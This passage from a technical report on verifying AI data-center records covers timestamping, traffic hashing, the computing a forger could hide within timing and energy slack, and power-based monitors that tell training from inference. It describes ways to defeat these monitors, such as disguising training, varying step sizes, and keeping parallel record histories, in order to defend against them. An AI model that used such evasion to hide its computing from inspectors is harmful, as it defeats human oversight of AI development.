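Suppose the beacon published the number at 02:59:00, and the token's time is 03:00:05, accurate to within one second. The operator must then have finished the file between 02:59:00 and 03:00:06, a range of 66 seconds.

The operator can get a weaker limit without a beacon by putting each token into the next batch. Nobody can predict the service's signature, so a batch that contains the 02:00 token must have been created after 02:00. With hourly commitments, the two limits are about an hour apart.

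As with the grid frequency, both limits apply to the finished file, and the operator could have prepared most of it earlier. The published number limits how early the contents could have been made only if the contents depend on it. For example, a training job could use the number as the seed for its random choices, such as the order of the training data. If the example job took its seed from a number published at 02:00 and the operator committed the results at 14:05, the job must have run between those times. To confirm that the job used the seed, the inspector would have to repeat part of the computation.

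Haber and Stornetta describe a telephone switch that could not process the next call without linking information from the previous one. A scheduler could likewise hold a job until it had a timestamp for the request. This works only if the operator can't bypass the scheduler.

Someone who learns the random number early can prepare a false file, so the operator must have no influence over the beacon. Alternatively, the operator and the inspector can produce the number together. In the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use for another purpose, each side chooses a secret number and commits to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control the result.

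### How the commitment interval limits rewriting

The operator can change a record freely until the service stamps it. If a site commits at intervals of *T* and writes a record *s* after the last commitment, the time left for changes is

*T* − *s*

plus the few seconds that the service takes to reply. With hourly commitments, the operator can rewrite a record from 02:00:10 for 59 minutes and 50 seconds, but one from 02:59 for only a minute. If records arrive evenly, the average is half an hour. After the commitment, any change produces a hash that doesn't match.

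Trusted timestamps would have severely restricted the forgeries described earlier. If an operator adds a job on 20 March and gives it times on 3 March, the false entry will be missing from the 3 March batches, and the inspector can see that it first appears 17 days late.

In the stretched-job example, the job ended at 11:00 and the operator changed the end time to 14:00. Once the true end time is in the 12:00 batch, it is too late to make that change, so the operator has at most an hour to decide to hide that the job has ended. It then also has to produce false rack readings and flow records for the next two hours and commit each batch on time, without knowing what the inspector will later ask about.

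Frequent commitments hinder an operator much less if it planned the deception in advance, because it can have false records ready before each deadline. They mainly prevent it from changing those records after it sees an inspector's questions or the electricity company's data.

A short interval helps only if the site commits every change made to a record. Slurm updates a job's entry when the job ends, so if the site hashed only the final table, someone could alter the start time while the job was running. The operator should commit the start and end as separate events.

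Delays in recording can also leave more time for records to be changed. On the MIT Supercloud, servers kept their readings on their own disks until the job finished. If a site made hourly commitments of only the central copies, the first readings from a twelve-hour job could remain open to change for up to 13 hours. It would be better for each server to send out a hash of its new readings every hour, even if the readings stay on its disk. A network failure has the same effect as a longer interval between commitments, so the inspector should treat records from a six-hour outage as open to change for at least six hours.

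Shorter intervals need very little storage. A commitment every minute produces 525,600 hashes a year, or about 17 megabytes. The interval an agreement should require depends less on storage than on how promptly the site's systems deliver their records.

### Omitted records and parallel sets

Timestamps cannot reveal a record that the operator never committed. The inspector can make omissions easier to notice by requiring the operator to commit a numbered batch every hour, even if nothing happened, with a record count. Each batch should also list its first and last job numbers, so that a missing job leaves a gap. If undeclared work never went through the scheduler, these measures don't help, and the inspector has to compare the committed records with the power and network data.

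An operator could also timestamp several versions of its history and later present the most convenient one. Adams and colleagues require the service to leave the client's identity out of the token, so an inspector can't search for the operator's other tokens. If the operator timestamps an honest and a false version of each hourly batch, it needs only 48 tokens for one day and can later choose among 2<sup>24</sup>, or almost 17 million, versions of that day.

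Linking the batches reduces this freedom. If each batch must contain the previous batch's token, 48 tokens produce only two complete histories. The operator would need about 34 million tokens to keep every combination available for a single day. But it could still maintain two linked chains indefinitely, one honest and one false.

The remedy is to count only commitments made in one place. The operator either sends each hash to the inspector as soon as it is ready or posts it under a registered name in an agreed public log. Without this rule, anchoring hashes in a blockchain doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can anchor two hashes as easily as one. Whoever runs the log could also dishonestly show different entries to different people, so several independent observers should compare the roots they receive.

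If the inspector receives every hash directly and notes the time on its own clock, it doesn't need an outside service to convince itself. The operator may still want a signed token in case the inspector later denies receiving a hash. A token also helps both sides prove their case to a third party.

### Compromised and colluding services

Anyone who steals a timestamping service's private key can sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including those from before the theft. They suggest that the service keep a complete list of the tokens it issued, which may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones. They also suggest that the client get tokens from two services, so that a thief would need both keys.

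Using two services also protects against collusion, as long as the operator doesn't control both. For an international agreement, each side could choose one service and accept only batches stamped by both services. A company whose business is signing dates may still falsify them, as WoSign did when it backdated certificates. Linked or published hashes add protection because they leave copies with people outside the service.

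Timestamps also weaken with age, as computers become faster and researchers find faults in old methods. The operator can renew them by having a new service stamp the file and its old token together before the old method fails. The 1991 paper proposed stamping only the old certificate, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected. If someone later learned to create two files with the same hash, a renewed certificate alone would no longer show which file was the original.

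### Authenticated time

An honest service will still issue wrong timestamps if its clock is wrong. Ordinary Network Time Protocol (NTP) messages offer little protection, because an attacker on the network may be able to imitate the time server or alter its replies. In 2020 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force released Network Time Security (NTS) as RFC 8915. According to *Network Time Protocols (ntp) Internet Drafts*, NTS authenticates the server and protects the messages against alteration.

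NTS does not check that the server has the right time. It also gives an inspector little evidence to examine later, because the client and server protect their messages with shared keys. An operator that kept those keys could forge a server's reply in its logs.

The Roughtime protocol (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026, *Roughtime*) addresses both problems. Each reply contains a time and an error radius, and the server signs it so that anyone with the server's public key can check it. The reply also depends on a nonce from the client, so the server must have signed it after receiving the request.

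A client can use these nonces to detect when a server's time is wrong. It asks server A first, then hashes A's reply with a random number and uses the result as the nonce for server B. B's reply must therefore be later than A's. Suppose A's time is 02:00:00 and B's is 01:20:00, each with a radius of three seconds. B's latest possible time, 01:20:03, is before A's earliest, 01:59:57, so at least one server is wrong. Anyone can use the signed replies to prove this.

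If B's clock had been forty minutes fast, this sequence would have looked normal. The client therefore queries the servers twice in the same order, so that A also answers after B. Ladd and Dansarie require at least three servers from different organizations, which also helps to identify which server is at fault.

An inspector could use Roughtime replies as time anchors for the machines that requested them. If the operator makes a nonce by hashing a batch of records with a random number, the reply also serves as a timestamp for the batch. Roughtime is less precise than NTP because its uncertainty radius is at least one second. In *Document Action*, a message to a mailing list on printing standards, Ira (2026) puts the intended accuracy at about ten seconds either way and notes that large cloud networks already use the protocol widely.

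The standards are at different stages:

- **NTS for NTP** has been a published standard since 2020.
- **Roughtime** received approval from the IESG, the IETF's steering group, on 17 March 2026 as an "Experimental" document, and was with the editors at the end of that month. Its signature method would not withstand a capable quantum computer.
- **NTS for PTP** was still a draft at the start of 2026, according to the IETF's *Network Time Protocols (ntp)*, and was on the agenda of an IETF meeting that February.

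These protocols protect the time on its way to a machine, but an operator who controls the machine can receive the correct time and still set the clock two hours slow.

### Hashing network traffic as it passes

In the traffic-hashing design by Cankaya and colleagues, network taps at the edge of the data center hash all traffic automatically, so the operator does not choose which records to commit. The operator has to keep the original data. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and check that it produces the same traffic.

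The hashes travel to the inspector over an optical fibre with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light to the operator. Both receive the hashes at practically the same time and stamp them with their own clocks, so neither has to trust the other's clock.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya and colleagues, explains why the taps don't send timestamps. The last digits of a precise time are hard to check, so a dishonest tap could use them to smuggle out secrets. For a similar reason, the operator's equipment in their design re-times the hashes before they reach the inspector. This adds a small delay, which the inspector has to include in the error bound.

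The operator does not decide what the taps hash, so it cannot leave traffic out or commit two versions of it. It also has no time to rewrite traffic, since the taps add each packet to the hash as it passes. Someone could still interfere with the hashes on their way to the inspector. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign the roots of hash trees, which would reveal any missing hashes.

In their working paper, Cankaya and colleagues leave open how much traffic each hash should cover, with options ranging from a single packet to a whole month of traffic. They estimate that a site with 100,000 accelerators could send 200 million packets a second if it served AI responses at full capacity. Hashing each packet separately would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash for every 200 million packets would reduce this to about a gigabyte a year, but the secure facility would then have to reproduce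 a full second of the site's output to check a single hash.

Closing each hash after a set number of packets also makes its timing depend on traffic. At 1% of full traffic, the same hash would take 100 seconds to complete, so its arrival time would date each packet less precisely. Closing each hash after a fixed time would avoid this.

An inspector could recover a very short message by hashing likely messages until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could find any meaningful text of fewer than seven words or word fragments within a month. Hashing packets in larger groups prevents this. Job records can be just as easy to guess, so an operator that commits them individually should add a secret random number to each before hashing.

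For the example job, the taps would provide good time anchors at the start, when the servers download data, and at the end, when they send out the results. In between, a training job may exchange little with the outside world. Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or much faster taps inside it. Hashed traffic proves what crossed the wire and when but, like a timestamped file, it doesn't prove that the operator's description of the work is true.

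Both papers describe designs that nobody has built. Cankaya and colleagues tested theirs only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built the main components separately, including equipment that removes hidden signals from traffic at such speeds. The complete system would also need guards and sensors to ensure no other connection leaves the building, and independent specialists would have to try to defeat it. Cankaya presents the working paper as a draft and invites experts to find its mistakes.

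## How much time and computing a forger could hide

Trusted timestamps stop an operator from changing a record after committing it, but the record may already have been false. Comparing it with other records won't expose a false time if the error is small enough to come from ordinary clock error and delays. An inspector who sets thresholds for these comparisons needs to know how much computing an operator could hide within that margin.

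Timing slack is how far someone can falsify a time before a stated test would notice, at a stated false-alarm rate (the share of honest records that the test wrongly flags). A simple formula converts it to computing:

hidden accelerator-hours = number of accelerators × slack in seconds / 3,600

One minute of slack on 4,000 accelerators is about 67 accelerator-hours. The slack figures for the example site were calculated for this report from the site's invented data.

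Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) describes a way to steal nuclear material that works when a plant's measurement errors are large enough to hide the loss. IAEA inspectors estimate the standard deviation of the "material unaccounted for" and typically investigate if the actual figure is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. They choose the false-alarm rate before running the test and usually keep it low, at 1% for example, to limit the number of false anomalies they have to investigate. Data-center inspectors should also set their threshold before seeing the results.

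### Slack in one timestamp

The six training jobs in the earlier alignment all ran the same software, so their residuals were small. A normal day at the site would include jobs with very different loading times. Suppose it has 200 jobs, and the residuals between their logged starts and the first full-load rack readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The inspector could then choose among these thresholds:

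| False-alarm rate per job | Threshold | False alarms among 200 honest jobs | Hidden by one 4,000-accelerator job at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 seconds | 10 a day | 44 accelerator-hours |
| 1% | 52 seconds | 2 a day | 57 accelerator-hours |
| 0.27% (three standard deviations) | 60 seconds | About one every two days | 67 accelerator-hours |

If someone moves a job's start time by exactly the 60-second threshold, the test catches the change only half the time, because the job's ordinary random error is as likely to bring the residual back under the limit as to push it over. The change must be about 93 seconds, or 103 accelerator-hours, to have a 95% chance of detection. The inspector should state both figures, since the 60-second threshold alone makes the test look stricter than it is.

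A better scheduler clock would hardly reduce this slack. The scheduler's error bound of 2.1 seconds limits how wrong an honest timestamp can be, but someone who edits the job table can enter any time. Comparing the table with another record, here the rack meter readings, is what limits a forger. Reading the meters every 30 seconds accounts for about 8.7 seconds of scatter in that comparison, and differences between jobs cause most of the rest. Reading them every second would reduce the standard deviation only from 20 seconds to about 18. Grouping similar jobs and giving each group its own baseline would probably help more.

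All of this assumes the operator did not falsify both records. If the operator shifted both by the same amount, the inspector needs the electricity company's meter to detect it.

### One step on a 15-minute meter

Even when a meter reports only 15-minute totals, the energy in an interval can show when a large change happened to within less than 15 minutes, as in the earlier alignment, so a forger doesn't have the full 15 minutes of slack.

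At its full load of 12 megawatts, the site uses 3 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes. Suppose the inspector can explain all but 1% of that, or 0.03 megawatt-hours. The example job draws 4.8 megawatts, so it would use the unexplained amount in

0.03 / 4.8 = 0.00625 hours = 22.5 seconds

If no other job starts or ends during the interval, the inspector can determine the job's start time to within about 22 seconds. If 5% of the energy is unexplained, that margin is about 112 seconds. The meter's clock error can add as much as 10 seconds to either margin. If the true and false times fall on opposite sides of an interval boundary, the discrepancy is split between two totals, and the part of the margin due to unexplained energy can double.

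Smaller jobs have more slack because they take longer to use the same energy.

| Accelerators in the job | Power | Slack with 1% unexplained | Slack with 5% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4.8 MW | 22.5 seconds | 112.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 90 seconds | 450 seconds |
| 400 | 0.48 MW | 225 seconds | No limit |
| 100 or fewer | 0.12 MW or less | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the job uses no more energy in a full interval than the amount the inspector cannot explain, so the records could omit the job entirely. Wherever there is a limit, a forger could hide the same amount of computing at each start or end, which is 25 accelerator-hours if 1% of the energy is unexplained and 125 if 5% is.

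The calculation also assumes that the load changes in a sudden step. Real loads can change very quickly, and *Trace Replay Simulation of MIT SuperCloud for Studying Optimal Sustainability Policies* (Brewer, 2025) gives the example of 20-megawatt swings within milliseconds on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. But a job's start includes a ramp-up of several minutes, and any error in estimating the energy used during it adds to the slack. The end of a job is often a cleaner step, so it may give a better date.

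The energy total is much weaker evidence when several jobs start or end in one interval, because errors in their recorded times can offset each other. Suppose two jobs with 4,000 accelerators each start at 02:03 and 02:10, but the job table shows 02:08 and 02:05. By 02:15 the jobs have run for 12 and 5 minutes, but the table implies 7 and 10. Both pairs add up to 17 minutes, and each job draws 4.8 megawatts, so the total of 1.36 megawatt-hours matches both the false times and the true ones.

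Each start is wrong by five minutes, more than 13 times the 22-second slack of an isolated step. The table omits 333 accelerator-hours of work that the first job's machines did and includes 333 that the second job's machines did not do. The inspector cannot work out two unknown start times from one total, and should therefore use the 22-second figure only for an interval with a single large change and an otherwise steady load.

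Intervals with only one job start or end may be uncommon. At 200 jobs a day, 400 starts and ends fall in 96 intervals, or about four in each. If they occurred at random, only about one in 65 would have an interval to itself, although many of the others would share theirs only with small jobs. Totals for each minute would help, because a forger's changes would have to offset each other within the same minute. If 1% of a one-minute total were unexplained, an isolated 4.8-megawatt step could also be timed to within 1.5 seconds. In practice the unexplained share would probably be higher, because short fluctuations have less time to average out.

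**How much energy stays unexplained.** Accounting for all but 1% of a data center's energy is difficult. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) describes a computer model that calculates Frontier's power use from its jobs. The model adds up the power drawn by the processors, memory, storage and network equipment in each server, then adds conversion losses, network switches and cooling pumps, for a total of 28.2 megawatts at full load. It treats the efficiency of power conversion as constant, which is accurate to within 1%. The error from that simplification alone could be as large as the 1% an inspector allowed for.

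The inspector should measure the unexplained share on undisputed days and find out whether it is random or constant. Suppose the inspector accepts at most 1%, or 25 accelerator-hours, in any one interval. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the limit for a whole day is 25 × √96, or about 245 accelerator-hours. If the inspector consistently overestimates the cooling load by 1% of the site's power, the error recurs in all 96 intervals, and a forger could hide 2,400 accelerator-hours, or 1% of the site's daily capacity.

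### Small changes to many jobs

Someone can also take a little from every job. If each of the 200 jobs uses an average of 1,000 accelerators, and the operator records each start 30 seconds too early, the job table overstates the day's declared work by

200 × 1,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 1,667 accelerator-hours

The hidden computing is 0.7% of the site's daily capacity of 240,000 accelerator-hours, equal to the output of 69 accelerators running all day. No single change would stand out, because 30 seconds is only 1.5 standard deviations. The number of alarms would still expose the operator, because about 13 jobs a day would exceed the 60-second threshold, and the inspector expects one every two days.

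The average residual is a more sensitive test. Random errors shrink when the inspector averages them, in proportion to the square root of the number of jobs:

20 / √200 = 1.4 seconds

With a threshold of three standard deviations, a shared bias above about 4 seconds triggers an alarm. A 4-second bias would hide 236 accelerator-hours, or 0.1% of capacity, but the test detects a bias exactly at the threshold only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection within a day, the bias has to be 6.6 seconds, which would hide 0.15% of capacity.

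These results depend on several assumptions that the inspector needs to check.

The test depends on an accurate baseline for the normal delay between a job's logged start and its full load. If the inspector calculates that delay from jobs the operator has already falsified, the baseline includes the bias and the test can't detect it. Unannounced supervised jobs provide a better baseline but still leave some uncertainty. In the earlier alignment, the average delay was uncertain by 3 seconds at the 95% level. Including that uncertainty raises the threshold from 4.2 seconds to 6.3, and the computing a forger could hide to 347 accelerator-hours.

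More jobs would not remove this uncertainty. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which repeated measurement reduces, from systematic error, which stays the same each time. Thirty days of data, or 6,000 jobs, would lower the threshold only to 4.7 seconds, because almost all the remaining error is in the baseline. The inspector would gain more from supervising more jobs.

This calculation assumes that the residuals are independent, but if storage is slow one afternoon, every job that starts then may load late. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the residuals of every pair of jobs raises the standard deviation of the average of 200 from 1.4 seconds to 4.7. The threshold then rises to 14 seconds, and the amount a forger could hide rises to 780 accelerator-hours. To measure this effect, the inspector can compare how much the daily averages vary with how much they would vary if the jobs were independent.

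Estimating hidden computing from a plain average of the residuals assumes that the falsified jobs are typical in size, because the average counts a job on 10 accelerators as much as one on 4,000. If the operator moves only ten starts by 30 seconds each, the average shifts by 1.5 seconds, which is unremarkable. But if each of those ten jobs uses 4,000 accelerators, the changes hide 333 accelerator-hours. Weighting each residual by the job's number of accelerators produces a shift of 6 seconds, which would raise an alarm because the weighted threshold in this example is about 5.2 seconds.

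This test assumes that the operator did not falsify the other record too. If the operator shifts both records by the same amount, the average residual stays normal however many jobs the inspector includes, as with a single job. The electricity company's daily energy total can still reveal false hours, but only if those hours change the site's power use.

Slack in many small pieces is also hard to use, because a large AI job can take longer to load than a 30-second idle gap between jobs. An operator would prefer to combine the pieces, for example by running 1,000 accelerators for 100 minutes. The daily total would still balance, but particular machines would show a long period of unexplained power use. The inspector should therefore check the hours of each machine as well as the total for the site.

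### A different job with the same hours and power

An operator could hide much more computing by recording the times correctly but misstating the work. Suppose the 4,000 accelerators in the example job ran from 02:00 to 14:00 and drew 4.8 megawatts, as recorded, but did different work from what the operator declared. A trusted timestamp or a match with the grid frequency would confirm only that the times are genuine.

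This substitute job uses 48,000 accelerator-hours, which is 20% of the site's capacity that day and about 200 times the 236 accelerator-hours that could escape the test of average residuals. The stretched job described earlier left an energy shortfall because half its accelerators were idle, but a substitute that keeps them all busy leaves none. No timing threshold, however strict, will detect the substitute, because the false statement is about what the machines did. The inspector needs evidence of the work they actually ran.

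Partial substitution is also possible. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the accelerator-hours a site used with the hours its declared work should have needed. The verifier estimates the hours needed by dividing the declared number of operations by the chip's theoretical speed and by its utilization, the fraction of that speed that the software achieves. They note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that about 50% is already common in AI training.

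Errors in utilization matter far more than errors in clocks. Suppose the declared work would take 48,000 accelerator-hours at 50% utilization, but the operator's software reaches 60%. The work takes 40,000 accelerator-hours, leaving 8,000 for something else. That is 120 times the computing available from one minute of slack at the start of the same job.

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilization, so that an operator gains nothing from software that is better than expected. This causes more false alarms. An inspector who assumed 60% utilization at an honest site that achieved 50% would find 8,000 accelerator-hours that the site could not account for. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such an operator technical help to reach the assumed utilization, possibly with compensation.

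They also consider checking each job for its expected physical signature, such as a characteristic pattern of power use over time. An operator might be able to fit the declared work into fewer accelerator-hours while keeping its signature, and they recommend researching whether this is feasible. Several experiments have since tested how much fast power measurements reveal.

### Recognizing the kind of work from one chip

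The records at the example site are too coarse to show what a chip is doing from moment to moment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Software trained on these samples distinguished AI training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

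The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the software on each disguise after it had been given examples of only the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An additional check for the brief power dip when a model updates itself raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. All the measurements came from a single chip, so they don't show whether the software would work on other chips.

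In November 2026, Kimpson instead trained a monitor only on the declared work, which was inference and idling. He also used one H200, and recorded 23.4 hours of current with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The monitor examined a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

The test-day recordings included training episodes of 5 to 240 seconds hidden among periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. Kimpson counted these 47 as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes, but they are weaker evidence than new alarms. The median delay for the other 141 episodes was 3.0 seconds.

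The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 10,000 accelerators each produced false alarms at this rate, the inspector would receive about 1,100 an hour. An inspector would have to set a much stricter threshold for each chip or respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. The rate is uncertain because the chip ran inference for only 28.5 minutes of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

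Kimpson found that a monitor that raises no alarms may have failed. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn the declared work and another to set its alarm threshold. When both sets omitted idling, the monitor signaled an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When only the learning set omitted it, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Training during the reference recordings can cause the same failure, even if it makes up only about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold.

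The inspector has to witness the reference recordings. They have to cover several days, because a reference from one day flagged 29% of normal inference on other days. Monitors also need regular tests with known training. A test with ordinary training exposed a monitor that had missed everything, but not one that missed only the best-hidden training, so the test cases should be as hard to detect as the work the inspector is worried about.

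An alarm shows only that the work differed from the declaration. Undeclared non-AI work and training runs that discarded their results also set it off. Kimpson did not test disguises designed to defeat the monitor, or a probe shared by several chips.

### Detecting training from a facility's power

A single power meter for a whole facility would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a simulation to study what such a meter could detect. In a large training run, the chips all compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls at a regular rate. Inference has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive at different times.

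The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or networks slow down, so it is hard to find with a test for one fixed frequency. The researchers used a method from sonar that splits the record into short overlapping pieces and looks for a frequency that stays strong and changes only gradually. In simulated five-minute records, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

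The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% when the meter took one reading a second, and to 32% when it averaged each reading over a full second. The example site's rack and utility meters are much too slow.

Of the eight types of disguise in the simulation, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest form of this variation hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute records. However, the inspector can watch for much longer, and over a day the method caught 87% of 200 such runs. In separate experiments with a small language model, training with extreme variation needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has measured whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

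The day-long test shows how to set a threshold for repeated checks. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total passed a higher limit. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, consistent with their target of 0.1%. Like the test of average job residuals, this method assumes that errors in different periods are independent. At a real site they may not be, so the inspector would need to set the limit using records from that site.

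The main limitation is that the data are synthetic. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they devised the inference part and did not check it against real power records. Other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger an alarm, and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The researchers suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the batteries or adding one to the batteries.

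Both this method and Kimpson's single-chip monitor look for training at a site that declared inference. The example site may have declared training instead, which would make a substitute training job much harder to recognize. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also detect permitted training, and that determining which run caused the signal, and how large it was, requires information about total energy.

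### An upper limit on hidden computing

In their October 2026 study of covert computing, revised in November, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that could have run without making the energy total suspicious. They assumed a perfect power meter and a verifier who had confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and in the declared number format.

The same amount of energy can power very different numbers of operations, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. An operator could declare work that might plausibly have used a lot of energy, run it in a way that uses less, and use the difference for other work.

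The limit is the smaller of two quantities:

energy limit = *s* × *h* + *b*

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *h* is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy limit rises with *h*, because more declared work gives more cover, while the capacity limit falls because less of the chip is free. The other values come from the researchers' energy measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators and from the chip's published maximum speeds:

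- *s* is the uncertainty in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one. Declared operations cost 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and hidden ones at least 0.51, so *s* is 1.09 / 0.51, or 2.14.
- *b* is 0.26 and represents uncertainty in the power the chip uses for everything except computing.
- *γ* is 2, because hidden work could use a number format with twice the published speed of the declared one.

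The two limits meet at 1.16 when *h* is 0.42, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period in its declared format. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the best case for the operator in every respect at once. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment only multiplied zeros, which is not useful work. The figure also relies on the chip's published speeds. At the speeds the researchers measured, *γ* would be 1.25 and the limit 91%. Hiding work is still possible in practice. The researchers ran pairs of real jobs that used the same total energy, and one job in each pair included hidden work equal to between 19% and 41% of capacity.

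Additional information can reduce the limit considerably. Each row in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The energy total, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under known conditions | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
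| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, since that affects its voltage and therefore its energy use. The researchers know of no ready-to-use method for determining it. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 100%. The last two rows are a case study and not a guarantee, because other useful work might use less energy than the two workloads the researchers measured.

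Even the lowest limit, 5.9% of capacity, is large compared with timing slack. If it applied to the whole example site, it would be 14,160 accelerator-hours a day, about 60 times the amount that could escape the test of average residuals. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured one chip model using its built-in energy counter and did not extend the formula to a facility with many chips.

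The limit applies only if the declared work ran, so it also doesn't cover a complete substitute job. To check that the work ran, the inspector could rerun parts of the declared job and compare the results with those the operator saved. A substitute that matched the declared hours and power would fail that comparison unless the operator had also produced the declared results.

### Choosing a threshold by what follows an alarm

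The best threshold depends partly on what the inspector does next. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The inspector can first ask the operator for clarification, then investigate a particular facility or job more closely, and then request access to normally confidential information. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that some or all of the operator's computing clusters shut down during the investigation. The parties to an agreement could also impose partial penalties to discourage an operator from hiding a large violation as many small, ambiguous ones.

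If the first response is only a question about a job's start time, two false alarms a day may be acceptable, and the inspector can use the 52-second threshold. Shutting down 10,000 accelerators loses 10,000 accelerator-hours of computing each hour, so it needs much stronger evidence than one unusual residual. An inspector can therefore use a low threshold to select jobs for a closer look and a higher threshold, based on records from different sources, to report a suspected violation.

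## Clock rules and records to require before an inspection

An inspector with a good threshold may still lack the data to apply it, for instance because nobody turned on the detailed synchronization logs. The parties to an agreement should therefore settle how accurate the site's clocks must be and which records the operator must keep before the first inspection takes place. Regulators of financial markets and electricity grids already make such rules, and a data-center agreement could borrow some of them.

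### Trading clocks in Europe and the United States

Someone investigating market manipulation has to know which of several orders came first, even if different firms recorded them. In the European Union, RTS 25 (Delegated Regulation 2017/574) set the required accuracy of trading clocks until 2 March 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) replaced it. The new regulation, 2025/1155, also covers companies that publish trade reports or combine them into a single feed. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) contain the limits for trading venues and their members.

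US brokers and exchanges report their orders to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, sets the clock rule for brokers in *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017). The CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020) gives a stricter limit for exchanges.

| Whose clock | Largest permitted difference from official time |
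|---|---|
| EU trading venues that take 1 millisecond or less to process an order, and firms that use high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds |
| Slower EU trading venues, and companies that publish or combine trade reports | 1 millisecond |
| EU trades that people agree by voice or negotiation | 1 second |
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 milliseconds |
| US orders that people handle manually | 1 second |

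The 50-millisecond tolerance for US brokers has to cover the error of the time source, the delay of its signal and the drift of the broker's clock. If the source is 5 milliseconds off and its signal takes 25 milliseconds to arrive, 20 milliseconds are left for drift. A clock drifting at 20 ppm uses that up in 1,000 seconds, so the broker has to correct it about every 16 minutes.

The EU law also requires trading venues and their members to show how their clocks trace back to UTC, identify the exact point where the system applies each timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. They must review the arrangement at least once a year. US brokers must log every synchronization and its result, note each time a clock exceeds the limit, and keep these logs for five years.

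Enforcement relies heavily on the firms themselves. A US broker must report a clock that drifts by 100 milliseconds, which is twice the limit, or that breaks the limit ten times within 24 hours. The report is due by 8 a.m. on the third trading day afterwards. A clock that was 90 milliseconds wrong nine times in a day would appear in the broker's log but would not trigger a report. Brokers also certify their clocks by 15 March each year, but according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization*, they keep the certificate on file and show it to regulators only on request.

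The EU law also allows a financial penalty for clock breaches. Exchanges that supply data for the EU's combined feed of share prices can receive part of the feed's revenue, and the company running the feed must consider clock breaches when deciding whether to suspend an exchange's payments. It can excuse a breach that had unusual or unavoidable causes.

### Recorders on the electricity grid

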